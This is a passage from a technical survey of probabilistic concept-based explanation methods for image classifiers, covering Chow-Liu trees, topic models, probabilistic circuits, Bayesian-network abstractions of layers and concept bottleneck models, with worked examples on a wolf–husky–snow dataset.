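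The Chow-Liu method finds the tree that fits the data best. It computes how strongly the variables in each pair depend on each other, then adds connections from the strongest down, skipping any that would close a loop. Here it adds snow–wolf (0.80) and snow–forest (0.60) and skips forest–wolf (0.48). This removes the apparent effect of forest, which scored a Cramér's V of 0.48 when tested alone.

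With less data the method can easily choose the wrong tree, but the probabilities it gives may still be close to correct. Suppose a third concept, branches, has a correlation of 0.98 with forest, and the true tree connects snow to forest and forest to branches. A small sample might connect snow to branches instead. The wrong tree then gives P(snow | forest) = 0.79, where the true value is 0.80. Bresler and Karzand prove more generally that the number of samples needed for accurate probabilities of pairs does not depend on the weakest connection in the tree, whereas the number needed to recover the tree exactly grows without limit as that connection gets weaker. A user therefore needs far fewer photographs to learn how often snow accompanies forest than to learn which concept the label is directly connected to.

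The proof assumes that a tree of this kind generated the data, which is unlikely for photographs. Bresler and Karzand's guarantee also weakens quickly for larger groups of variables. If all pair probabilities are accurate to within 0.01, the probabilities for three variables are guaranteed to be accurate only to within 0.24.

Weights on pairs can't express a rule like "wolf if exactly one of snow and forest is present". If the four combinations of snow and forest are equally common, all three pairs of variables have zero correlation under this rule, so the model also needs a weight on the product of all three. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) uses such larger combinations to explain a network's score as a sum of contributions. Each combination contributes only when all its parts are present in the input. Different inputs can produce different graphs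 of these combinations, so each graph is a local explanation.

### Graphs taken from the network itself

All the models so far start from an occurrence table. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging using Concept Graphs* (2020), Kori, Natekar and colleagues instead built a graph from the weights of a trained network. They decided against a Bayesian network for diabetic eye disease, with nodes such as haemorrhages and exudates (deposits in the retina). They expected it to be completely transparent but hard to make as accurate as a neural network, and it would have needed concept labels that are seldom available.

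The method groups a layer's filters (small grids of weights) by similarity and treats each group as a concept. To show what a group responds to, it sets the other groups in the layer to zero and makes a saliency map. The concepts are then linked in a graph. To decide whether to draw an arrow from group A in one layer to group B in a later one, the method runs the network twice. The first run switches off everything except A in the earlier layer and records the later layer's output. The second run also switches off everything except B in the later layer. If the two outputs share enough information, the graph gets an arrow from A to B. A path through the graph is called an "inference trail".

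Kori and colleagues applied this to a network that outlines brain tumours and one that grades eye disease from retina photographs. The groups were not very distinct, with silhouette scores of 0.241 and 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more compact and better separated groups. The trail for one type of tumour tissue went from edges to white matter, then to the tumour boundary, the side of the brain and the lower tumour boundary.

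One radiologist and one ophthalmologist commented on the trails. The radiologist said the order resembled how a radiologist thinks, but added that a specialist sees this kind of tumour at once and generally can't break that perception down into such steps. The ophthalmologist recognised features in the eye trails that doctors use for grading. The trail for severe disease also included what might be laser scars. Such scars come from treatment, so a network that relies on them may partly be detecting that a doctor has already treated the eye. A user would want to know this, but the graph has no probabilities to show how often it happens.

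*GLANCE* (Kori, Glocker and Toni, 2022) replaces the groups of filters with features that can be changed one at a time. The method trains an image generator to rebuild pictures from the classifier's activations, and aligns some of the generator's inputs with known properties, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit. To look for arrows, it changes one feature, generates the new picture, passes it through the classifier's layers and checks which other features have changed. This can show an arrow's direction when counts alone cannot. If the arrow runs from snow to forest, changing snow also changes forest, but not the reverse.

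The procedure also removes indirect arrows. Suppose changing feature 1 also changes features 2 and 3. The method then sets only feature 2 to its new value. If feature 3 changes by the same amount as before, the method keeps the arrow from 2 to 3 and drops the one from 1 to 3.

Kori and colleagues compared GLANCE with two standard structure-learning methods on four artificial sets of digits with known causal relations, and also used it to produce a graph of ten facial attributes for a gender classifier. They report a faithfulness index of 0.97 for its local explanations, against 0.92 for the next best method and 0.22 for LIME. The high value is unsurprising, because the index measures how much information the explanations share with the generator's features, and GLANCE computes its explanations from those features. The test of the graphs compares them with the process that generated the data,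 although they are meant to describe what the classifier learned. If a classifier ignored thickness, a graph that correctly left thickness out would score lower.

More recent work derives the graph from the network's parameters. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) builds one global graph of the concepts in a vision transformer (an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches), as well as graphs for single predictions. The global graph doesn't depend on any particular input, so the probe dataset doesn't influence its connections. People still have to interpret the concepts, and according to the paper, the global graphs do not fully capture causal relations.

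### Topic models

A topic model treats concepts as hidden causes that nobody has recorded. It was developed for documents. Each document has its own mixture of topics, and each word comes from one topic in the mixture. For images, patches take the place of words. If θₖ is the share of concept k in a picture, then a patch with activations e has probability

P(e | θ) = θ₁ P(e | concept 1) + … + θ_K P(e | concept K).

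Wang, Tan and Wang (2024), in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, built such a model, PACE, for vision transformers and added the predicted label to it. PACE assumes that each photograph and its label arise as follows:

1. Draw the shares θ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of shares that add up to 1.
2. For each patch, draw one concept according to these shares.
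3. Draw the patch's activations from that concept's Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean and covariance.
4. Draw the predicted label n with probability proportional to exp(ηₙ · z̄), where z̄ holds the fraction of patches with each concept and ηₙ the weights for that label.

PACE gives more weight to patches that receive more attention in the transformer. It also has a term that rewards assigning similar concepts to a photograph and an altered copy of it.

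Exact fitting is infeasible, so PACE uses variational inference, which approximates the exact probabilities of the hidden concepts as closely as possible with simpler ones. The program alternates between estimating the concepts in each patch and photograph from the current Gaussians and recomputing each Gaussian from the patches that belong to it. PACE then gives explanations at three levels: Gaussians for the dataset, concept shares for each photograph and concept probabilities for each patch.

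To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the transformer's label from the explanation of each photograph, and tested it on new photographs. They used artificial pictures of coloured squares and three real datasets. These are the accuracies for PACE and two of the five methods they compared it with:

| | Colours (2 classes) | Flowers (102) | Cars (196) | Birds (200) |
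| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACE | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Saliency maps | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| CRAFT | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With about 200 classes, an accuracy of 0.50 is far above chance, but a linear model using the 100 concept shares still fails to recover half of the labels for cars. Some of the accuracy may also come from the predicted label itself, because PACE uses it to estimate the shares for a test photograph. When the researchers altered the photographs, PACE's explanations changed least, by 5 to 20 per cent, compared with 35 to 48 per cent for saliency maps. But PACE had been fitted to be stable under the same type of alteration.

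None of these measures involves a person. Somebody has to name PACE's concepts by looking at the patches nearest to each mean. Wang and colleagues described three concepts for the black-footed albatross this way, as ocean background, brown feather and long wing. The number of concepts is also fixed in advance. In early trials, using fewer than 100 concepts missed important ones, and using more than 100 produced duplicates.

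*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) casts some doubt on the patch-level explanations. It tried a different concept method on a vision transformer. The concepts could rebuild the network's activations, but their maps were diffuse and did not pick out parts of objects. The paper attributes this to the transformer mixing information from the whole picture into every patch. Concepts defined by colour or texture, such as "yellow peel", were easier to locate. Many of PACE's published examples are of this kind, including coloured squares, purple petals and brown feathers, so they may overstate how well it locates other concepts.

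A topic model is also limited in how it relates concepts to one another. *The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies* (2007) points out that the standard model treats topics as a flat set with no direct relationships, and proposes arranging them in a tree. The Dirichlet distribution adds a further limit. The shares add up to 1, so more of one concept leaves less for the others, and under a Dirichlet distribution any two shares are negatively correlated. In the running example, the model can find both snow and forest in a given photograph, but its distribution over photographs can't represent forest's tendency to accompany snow.

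### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit writes the joint distribution as nested weighted sums and products. In the following circuit for the running example, a name in square brackets is 1 if it applies to the photograph and 0 otherwise:

P = 0.5 [snow] (0.8 [forest] + 0.2 [no forest]) (0.9 [wolf] + 0.1 [husky])
+ 0.5 [no snow] (0.2 [forest] + 0.8 [no forest]) (0.1 [wolf] + 0.9 [husky]).

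Setting both of a variable's brackets to 1 ignores that variable. With [snow] and [no snow] both at 1, the probability of forest and wolf is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.37, as in the table. This works because the factors of each product involve different variables and the terms of each sum involve the same variables. The computation takes a single pass through the circuit, so the time it takes grows with the size of the circuit, while the time needed to add up a full table doubles with every added concept.

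A program can build a circuit from an occurrence table by repeatedly splitting the table. Splitting the rows into groups of similar photographs gives the sums, and splitting the columns into groups of nearly independent variables gives the products. The program estimates the weights from the share of rows in each group. Circuits can represent any distribution over yes-or-no variables, but some distributions require an enormous circuit. A learned circuit is also harder to read than a small Bayesian network, because its sums may stand for groups of photographs that have no name. Neural Probabilistic Circuits put such a circuit inside the classifier itself. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) uses a related type of circuit without probabilities. It turns a classifier that is already a Bayesian network into one logical formula per class, and a program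 can efficiently compute the reasons for a decision from these formulas.

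## Asking conditional questions about inputs, features and labels

A classifier computes a label from an input. With a joint distribution over concepts and labels, a program can compute the probability of any of these variables given any others. The list below covers the questions that matter most for explaining a classifier. The examples use the thousand photographs, with two more invented columns for the true animal and for whether one feature in a hidden layer is high or low.

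- The label given concepts, P(label | concepts). In the running example, P(wolf | snow) = 0.90.
- Concepts given the label, P(concepts | label). Here P(snow | wolf) = 0.90 and P(forest | wolf) = 0.74.
- One concept given another concept and the label, P(concept | other concept, label). Only 50 photographs without snow got the label wolf, and 10 of these contain forest, so P(forest | wolf, no snow) = 10/50 = 0.20.
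- A hidden feature given an input feature, P(hidden feature | input feature). If the hidden feature is high in 480 of the 500 snowy photographs, P(high | snow) = 0.96.
- Concepts given a particular mistake, P(concepts | true label, predicted label). If the classifier labelled 60 huskies as wolves and 54 of those photographs contain snow, P(snow | true husky, predicted wolf) = 0.90.
- The most probable full assignment, which is the combination of values for all the variables that maximises P(snow, forest, label). Here two combinations tie at 0.36. One is snow, forest and wolf, and the other is no snow, no forest and husky.

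Most of these answers mean little without a second one for comparison. For example, forest appears in 74 per cent of the photographs labelled wolf, but in only 20 per cent of those without snow. It also appears in 20 per cent of all photographs without snow, so when there is no snow, the wolf label doesn't change the probability of forest.

The natural comparison for the huskies mistaken for wolves is with the huskies that the classifier got right. Suppose there are 440 of these and 40 of their images contain snow (9 per cent), against 90 per cent for the mistaken ones. The classifier then mistook 54 of the 94 huskies in snow for wolves (57 per cent), but only 6 of the 406 others (1.5 per cent). Users of the system from Vasu and Mangannavar can type questions in ordinary language about a class, a pair of classes that the classifier confuses, or an attribute.

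The 0.96 for the hidden feature also needs a comparison. If the feature is high in 480 of the photographs without snow too, it has nothing to do with snow. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* computes class averages separately for each layer, so they can be compared between early and late layers.

The most probable assignment need not be typical. If 20 independent concepts are each absent from 90 per cent of photographs, the most probable combination is that all of them are absent, but this has a probability of only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

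### "All doctors have coats" and "all coats mean doctor"

P(wolf | snow) and P(snow | wolf) are both 0.90 here, but only because the number of photographs containing snow equals the number labelled wolf. Usually the two probabilities differ. In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) give the example of a classifier that predicts people's jobs from photographs. One might ask whether everyone it classifies as a doctor wears a lab coat, or whether it classifies everyone in a lab coat as a doctor. They object that earlier methods, including that of Kim and colleagues, produce a single score from which neither question can be answered.

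Suppose such a classifier labels 200 of 1,000 photographs "doctor", and 190 of these show a lab coat. Chemists and pharmacists wear coats too, so 475 photographs show one in total. Then P(coat | doctor) = 190/200 = 0.95, while P(doctor | coat) = 190/475 = 0.40. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(doctor | coat) = P(coat | doctor) × P(doctor) / P(coat) = 0.95 × 0.20 / 0.475 = 0.40.

A coat is nearly necessary for the label and far from sufficient. People often confuse these two directions.

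Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili distinguish four relations between a concept and a class. They define them with sets, but each amounts to a conditional probability of exactly 0 or 1:

- Necessary: every input with the label has the concept, so P(concept | label) = 1.
- Sufficient: every input with the concept gets the label, so P(label | concept) = 1.
- Negative necessary: no input with the label has the concept, so P(concept | label) = 0.
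- Negative sufficient: every input without the concept gets the label, so P(label | no concept) = 1.

A single counterexample breaks any of these, and real data nearly always contain some. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili therefore measure how close each relation comes to holding. For "necessary", the measure works as follows:

1. Run the classifier and a concept detector on a sample of inputs, which need no labels. Each input gets a probability T for the class and a probability C for the concept.
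2. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. Let a be the number of inputs with T above t and C above 1 − t. Let b be the number of counterexamples, which have T above t but C below 1 − t. Let c be the number with T below t and C below 1 − t.
3. Compute p = a/(a + b) and r = c/(c + b), and combine them into F1 = 2pr/(p + r).
4. Do this for every threshold, and take the area under the curve of F1 against t as the score.

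The score for "sufficient" comes from swapping T and C. The two negative scores use 1 − C in place of C.

If all the probabilities in the coat example are 0 or 1, the threshold makes no difference. For "necessary", a = 190, b = 10 and c = 515, so p = 0.95, r = 0.98 and the score is 0.97. For "sufficient", the counterexamples are the 285 people in coats whom the classifier did not label as doctors, so p = 0.40, r = 0.64 and the score is 0.49.

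Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili read a score of about 0.5 as no relation. They prove this holds when T and C are independent and both spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the probabilities from real classifiers are rarely spread that way. If a label applies to 1 per cent of photographs, an unrelated concept appears in 90 per cent, and all probabilities are 0 or 1, the concept scores 0.94 as necessary for the label. Common concepts can therefore look necessary for rare classes, so a reader needs to know how common the concept is overall.

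The concept detector is a copy of the classifier from some chosen layer onwards. It starts with the classifier's weights and is trained further on examples to detect the concept. The reasoning is that if the copy can't learn the concept, the later layers of the classifier can't have used it. If the copy does learn the concept, the classifier may still ignore it, because the copy may have picked it up during retraining.

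Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili tested the measures on photographs of dogs and cats with a one-word caption stamped on each. When the caption always matched the animal during training, the caption "dog" scored 0.98 as necessary for the label dog. When the captions were random, they found no relation. At an earlier layer of the network trained on matching captions, the caption "cat" scored 0.78 as negative necessary and 0.89 as negative sufficient for the label dog. With a simpler linear detector, the four scores at that layer were similar and did not show the relation.

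In another test, the sample contained all four combinations of animal and caption. Kim and colleagues' approach measures whether moving the activations towards a concept would raise the score for a class. By that measure, the caption "cat" supported the label dog in every picture, although the two had never occurred together in training. The negative necessary score was 0.96, as expected. The mixed captions matter because if the word had always matched the animal in the sample too, no dog would have carried the word "cat", and even a network that ignored the captions would have scored high.

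Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili say the sample should represent the inputs the network is likely to receive, and they also recommend checking the detectors. In an existing benchmark, the detectors for sheep, cow and elephant all responded most strongly to dirt fields such as racecourses, so a user who asked how often racecourses contain elephants would have got a surprisingly high answer.

### Why narrow questions have uncertain answers

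Among these thousand photographs, P(forest | wolf, no snow) is exactly 0.20. Usually, though, the photographs are a sample and the user wants to know about others like them. In that case 0.20 is an estimate from 50 photographs, and a different 50 would probably not have contained exactly 10 with forest.

A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share. For an observed share p among n photographs it is

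[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. If someone repeated the sampling many times and computed the interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true share. With p = 0.20 and n = 50, the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.33.

| Question | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forest given wolf | 370 of 500 | 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
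| Forest given wolf and no snow | 10 of 50 | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Wolf given sledge | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.44 to 1.00 |

Each added condition leaves fewer photographs. If each condition holds for half of the remaining photographs, five conditions reduce a thousand to about 31. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as much data. The intervals account only for sampling error, not for a detector that mistakes pale sand for snow or a user who tries a hundred narrow questions and reports the most striking answer.

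An experiment in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (McMillan, 2020) shows that even a short condition can leave few examples. For a given picture, a program searched for a short condition that the picture's activations in a hidden layer met and that predicted the label a handwritten-digit classifier gave it. McMillan judged each condition by its precision, P(label | condition), and its recall, P(condition | label). For ten pictures labelled 7, the conditions involved about three of the layer's 4,732 activations, with an average precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.12. Almost every picture that met such a condition got the label 7, but most pictures labelled 7 didn't meet it.

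The program then looked for conditions on the pixels that predicted the conditions on the activations. Each involved 12.4 of the 784 pixels on average, and recall fell to 0.005. Of 1,000 pixel conditions, 51 per cent matched none of the 40,000 pictures McMillan had set aside for testing, so their precision was undefined. The rest had an average precision of 0.996. McMillan adds that the conditions are statistical explanations, not causal ones, and might in principle involve activations that have no effect on the output.

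A statistical model can narrow the range by also using photographs with other labels. In the Bayesian network where snow points to forest and to the label, forest doesn't depend on the label once snow is known. The model therefore computes P(forest | wolf, no snow) from all 500 photographs without snow, 100 of which contain forest. The estimate is again 0.20, but the interval shrinks to between 0.17 and 0.24. The interval is narrower only because the model assumes this independence. If the assumption is false, the interval may well exclude the true value.

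### Summing out the other variables

Answering a question with a Bayesian network usually involves variables that the question doesn't mention. To get P(wolf | forest) from the same network, a program has to remove snow, which it does by adding up over both of its values. This is called variable elimination:

1. Fix forest at "yes". Its probability is 0.80 if there is snow and 0.20 if there isn't.
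2. For wolf, multiply the entries of the three tables for each value of snow. With snow the product is 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.36, and without snow it is 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.01. The sum is 0.37.
3. Do the same for husky. The products are 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.04 and 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.09, and the sum is 0.13.
4. Divide by the total, so that the two probabilities add up to 1. P(wolf | forest) = 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.13) = 0.74.

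To find a most probable assignment, the program takes the largest product where it would otherwise add.

With more variables, a program can remove them one at a time. The third concept from the previous section, branches, agrees with forest in 99 per cent of photographs. To find P(wolf | branches), the program can first sum out forest, which gives P(branches | snow) = 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.794, and 0.206 without snow. It can then sum out snow as before, which gives 0.735. In a chain of 20 such variables, with one observed and one in question, adding up every combination of the other 18 would take 262,144 terms per label, while elimination needs only 18 small sums.

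The saving depends on the graph. Removing a variable creates a new table over the variables that shared a table with it. In a chain, this table is always small. If snow points to 20 concepts and the label, removing snow first creates a table with 2²¹ entries, about two million. Removing the unobserved concepts first avoids this, because each one's probabilities sum to 1, so it drops out of the calculation.

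In a densely connected graph, every order leads to a large table. A table over 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion entries. Finding the best order is also a hard problem. When the same network is used for many questions, it can save time to do the slow part once and compile the network into a circuit, as *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* does.

If even that takes too much computation, a program can approximate the answer. It draws many imaginary photographs from the network, keeps those that match the conditions and counts. Narrow questions are difficult here too, because few photographs match. For example, only 5 per cent would be labelled wolf and have no snow. But the program can always draw more, whereas the supply of real photographs is limited.

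### A Bayesian network built from a classifier's layers

Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, applied these ideas to the inside of a classifier. They wanted smaller models for safety testing, because methods that work on single neurons scale badly. They also proposed querying the models as a global explanation. The construction has five steps:

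1. Choose some layers, run the training inputs through the classifier and record each layer's values.
2. Compress the values of each layer into a few hidden features. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the values vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions that are as statistically independent as possible. In both cases, a feature is a weighted sum of the layer's values.
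3. Cut the range of each feature into intervals, because the probability tables need a finite number of values. The intervals can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of training inputs, or the cuts can fall where values are rare. Optional extra intervals at both ends cover values that no training input produced.
4. Make each feature a node, and draw an arrow from every feature of one chosen layer to every feature of the next.
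5. Fill the tables by counting inputs, as for any Bayesian network with a fixed graph.

Berthier and colleagues describe two kinds of query. In what they call causal reasoning, a user fixes a feature of the first layer and asks which label becomes most probable. In evidential reasoning, the user fixes a label and asks how the probabilities of the first layer's features change. Both queries are answered with ordinary conditional probabilities, which a program can compute by elimination.

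The choice of arrows affects the second direction most. Since no arrows connect features within the first layer, the model treats those features as independent. If snow and forest were two such features, the model would leave out their tendency to appear together and give P(forest | wolf) as 0.50 instead of the true 0.74. PCA reduces this problem because its features are uncorrelated over the training inputs, but uncorrelated features can still depend on one another.

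The tables also grow exponentially with the number of features. With three features per layer and five intervals each, a node has 5³ = 125 combinations of parent values. With ten features it would have nearly 10 million, far more than the 60,000 training pictures in the standard set of handwritten digits. Berthier and colleagues acknowledge this growth and recommend keeping the number of features small.

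The paper reports no answers to queries in either direction. Its experiments generate tests for two small digit classifiers. A program looks for an interval of a feature's values that the test pictures rarely or never reach, then picks a picture that comes close. It solves a set of linear constraints to produce a slightly altered picture whose feature should fall in that interval. The researchers ran this hundreds of times, for up to 100 rounds each, starting from 10, 100 or 1,000 pictures.

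In the runs that aimed at single intervals, between 10 and 60 per cent of rounds produced a new test picture. Some of the new pictures made the classifier change its label, mostly within the first 30 to 40 rounds. These label changes came mainly from runs that used the extra intervals at the ends, which suggests that testing values never seen in training is a good way to find mistakes. The share of intervals the pictures reached rose in jumps, with long plateaus between them. The altered pictures often missed their target interval, because a few features can't represent a whole layer exactly. PCA and ICA did about equally well.

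Berthier and colleagues suggest two further uses, which they did not test either. A user could refit the tables on new data and compare them with the old ones to detect changes in the inputs. A user could also flag any input to which the model gives a probability of zero, since every input used to fit the tables has a probability above zero. With sparse tables, however, this could also flag an ordinary new input that contains a combination absent from the fitting data.

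An explanation would also need names for the features, which the paper does not try to provide. Without names, an answer such as "the second feature of the first layer is usually in its third interval when the label is 7" is of little use.

### Later work on these networks

The follow-up work was mostly about testing. In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues tried to measure how much each hidden feature matters by moving one feature at a time into a neighbouring interval and recording how much the Bayesian network's probabilities changed. They used a digit classifier with a validation accuracy of 99.38 per cent and a classifier of small colour photographs with 81.00 per cent. Comparing probabilities in this way also detected most attacks that slightly alter pictures to fool the classifier, but it sometimes missed attacks of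 one well-known type. Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues later used importance weights to decide which features a set of test inputs should cover.

In one experiment, Alshareef and colleagues altered only the recorded values of one first-layer feature and refitted the tables, without running the classifier again. The second layer's tables changed, but the third layer's did not. This follows from the procedure, although Alshareef and colleagues call it surprising. The third layer's tables contain only features from the second and third layers, whose values had stayed the same. The experiment therefore can't show whether a change in the first layer would affect the classifier's label.

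The paper also concedes that its version of the Bayesian network does not relate the features to the classifier's decisions. A query from input to label needs a node for the label. Alshareef (2023), in *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*, added one and filled its table by counting:

P(label | intervals) = training inputs with these intervals and this label / training inputs with these intervals.

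The label node can have arrows from only the last layer's features or from the features in all layers. With three layers, three features per layer and three intervals per feature, the label node has 27 combinations of parent values in the first case and 19,683 in the second. Alshareef expected the second option to be more accurate but slower, and judged the resulting network a decent approximation of the classifier.

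However, this count uses the true labels from the training data, so a user could not ask which features are typical of the classifier's mistakes. Recording the predicted labels as well would solve this with almost no extra work, since the classifier already produces them.

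## Classifiers with a probabilistic concept model built in

Berthier and colleagues fitted their Bayesian network to a finished classifier, so the network and the classifier could disagree. Some researchers instead build a probabilistic model of concepts into the classifier, so that users query part of the classifier itself.

### The concept bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept encoder gives each concept a score, such as 0.7 for snow, and a label predictor computes the label from these scores alone. Engineers can train the two parts independently, train the encoder first, or train both at once on a weighted sum of concept errors and label errors (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*). A user who sees a wrong concept score can correct it, and the predictor recomputes the label.

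The scores do not define a joint distribution over the concepts. Suppose the encoder gives a blurred photograph 0.5 for snow and 0.5 for forest. The probability that it contains both could be anything from 0 to 0.5. If a user corrects snow to "yes", the forest score stays at 0.5, although 80 per cent of the snowy photographs in the running example contain forest. The model also has no probabilities for concepts in general, because it computes scores only for a given input. Users therefore can't learn from the model alone how often forest occurs among the photographs it labels wolf.

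### Energies that link input, concepts and label

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a model that answers such questions. An energy is a number that is lower the better two things fit together. To turn energies into probabilities, the model uses

P(label | input) = exp(−E(input, label)) / sum of exp(−E(input, label′)) over all labels.

If a photograph has energy 1 with wolf and 3 with husky, the probability of wolf is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.05) = 0.88.

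One network computes an energy for the input x and the label y, a second for the input and each concept, and a third, called the global network, for all the concepts c and the label. The joint energy is a weighted sum:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ₁ E_concept(x, c) + λ₂ E_global(c, y).

To classify a picture, the program searches for the combination of concepts and label with the lowest joint energy, E. When a user corrects one concept, the probability of each combination of the other concepts and the label is proportional to exp(−E). Suppose the blurred photograph gives no information about the label or either concept, and exp(−E_global) equals the shares in the occurrence table. With λ₂ = 1, correcting snow to "yes" raises the probability of forest from 0.50 to 0.80 and that of wolf from 0.50 to 0.90.

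Questions about many pictures need a further step. Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule, P(c | y) = P(y | c) P(c) / P(y), and take P(y | c) from the global network. For P(c), the method multiplies the separate concept probabilities for each input and averages the products over all inputs. Each product treats the concepts as independent within one picture, but the average can still show that forest tends to accompany snow. Adding up over the remaining concepts then gives

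P(concept | other concept, y) = P(both concepts | y) / P(other concept | y).

If the averages are 0.40 for snow with forest and 0.10 for snow without it, and the global network gives wolf a probability of 0.90 in both cases, then P(forest | snow, wolf) = 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09) = 0.80.

A plain bottleneck can also do this calculation if it is given a set of inputs to average over, and Xu and colleagues' own appendix shows such probabilities for two rival bottleneck models. Their main advance is therefore the ability to update the other concepts within a single picture. The 112 bird concepts in one experiment also have about 5 × 10³³ possible combinations, far too many to add up. Xu and colleagues trained the global network on a sample of combinations and computed the conditional probabilities from outputs of 0 or 1, which is presumably close to counting the classifier's rounded predictions.

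### How accurate the model and its probabilities are

The experiments used photographs of 200 bird species, faces sorted into 256 classes with 8 concepts, and 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts. The table gives the percentage of correct labels. The last two rows are for the energy model with only one route to the label.

| | Birds | Faces | Animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 82.6 | 29.1 | 92.9 |
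| Plain bottleneck | 75.9 | 24.6 | 90.7 |
| Energy model | 81.2 | 34.3 | 91.2 |
| Energy model, image to label only | 82.5 | 26.5 | 90.9 |
| Energy model, through concepts only | 72.6 | 17.5 | 90.5 |

The energy model got all 112 concepts right for 71.3 per cent of the bird photographs, compared with 36.4 per cent for the plain bottleneck. Every other choice of weights that Xu and colleagues tried gave about 68 per cent.

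They checked the conditional probabilities against frequencies in the dataset's annotations. For the black-and-white warbler, the average error was 0.0033 for two concepts occurring together and 0.0096 for one concept given another. Across all species, it was 0.0017 for one concept given another. These errors are very small, but most of the joint probabilities for the warbler are close to 1, so a model that recognised the species and recalled its usual features would also do well on this test. The annotations are also imperfect. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) lists noisy concept labels as a problem in all three datasets.

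More importantly, agreement with the dataset does not show that the classifier uses these relations to choose a label. The formula for P(c | y) links concepts to labels through the global network, but the classifier also uses a direct route from image to label. On birds, this direct route was more accurate by itself than the full model. When classifying, Xu and colleagues gave the global energy a hundredth of the weight of the other two energies. Cutting that weight by another factor of 100 lowered accuracy on birds only from 81.2 to 80.5 per cent. Correcting concepts also improved the labels less than in a plain bottleneck model, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the plain model's strict bottleneck.

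### Attributes passed to a circuit

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, keep the bottleneck strict. Their attributes are groups of concepts, such as colour with the values red, blue and so on. A neural network estimates a probability for each value of each attribute, and a probabilistic circuit supplies the probability of the label given the attributes:

P(y | x) = sum over all attribute combinations a of P(y | a) × P(a₁ | x) × … × P(a_K | x).

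This formula assumes that the attributes contain everything in the picture that matters for the label, and that they are independent of one another once the picture is known.

Suppose the network gives a photograph a probability of 0.7 for snow and 0.6 for forest, and we use the circuit from the running example. The four combinations contribute 0.378 (both), 0.252 (snow only), 0.018 (forest only) and 0.012 (neither) to the probability of wolf, which is therefore 0.66. Chen and colleagues call the combination with the largest contribution the most probable explanation. Here it is "snow and forest", although forest makes no difference to the label. A reader could easily think that every attribute in such an explanation is a reason for the label.

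Training has three stages. The first trains the attribute network on annotated pictures. The second builds the circuit, either by learning it from the annotations or by turning human-written rules into products weighted by how often each rule holds. The third adjusts the network and the circuit together to improve the predicted labels.

Chen and colleagues prove that the whole model's error is at most the sum of the individual attributes' errors plus twice the circuit's error. This sum can grow quickly. Skirzyński and colleagues give the example of a Sudoku board, which is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are. If each check is independently wrong 1 per cent of the time, the model mislabels 24 per cent of valid boards, even with a perfect rule for combining the checks. Chen and colleagues' bound for this case is 27 per cent.

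Chen and colleagues tested the model on adding two handwritten digits and on classifying German traffic signs, faces (127 classes) and animals (50 kinds). The figures are percentages of correct labels.

| | Digit sums | Traffic signs | Faces | Animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 99.9 | 37.0 | 93.4 |
| Plain bottleneck | 98.6 | 99.8 | 16.6 | 82.3 |
| Circuit learned from data | 99.2 | 99.9 | 33.7 | 87.3 |
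| Circuit built from rules | 99.2 | 99.9 | 31.7 | 68.5 |

They also removed one attribute at a time from the traffic-sign model. Removing colour or shape hardly lowered accuracy, but removing the symbol or the text lowered it a lot, since nothing else separates one speed limit from another. Because the attributes determine the label in this model, the result shows what the classifier depends on. A mistake can also be explained by looking for attribute probabilities that would correct it. In one example, changing the second digit from 4 to 9 changed the sum from 11 to 16. Such changes corrected most mistakes on digits and signs, but fewer on faces and animals.

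### Counting motifs beside the network

ExplaiNet does without named concepts. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024), in *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, start with a network that slides small filters over the picture and add a model that counts patterns in the filters' activations:

1. An extra layer strengthens the most active filter at each position more than the others. During training, this filter's weights also change more.
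2. At each position, a program lists the most active filters in order of strength, for example 7, 3, 12, 1.
3. A program designed to find recurring patterns in DNA groups these lists into at most 96 motifs per level of the network. The filter numbers are first rewritten in base four, to match the four letters of DNA.
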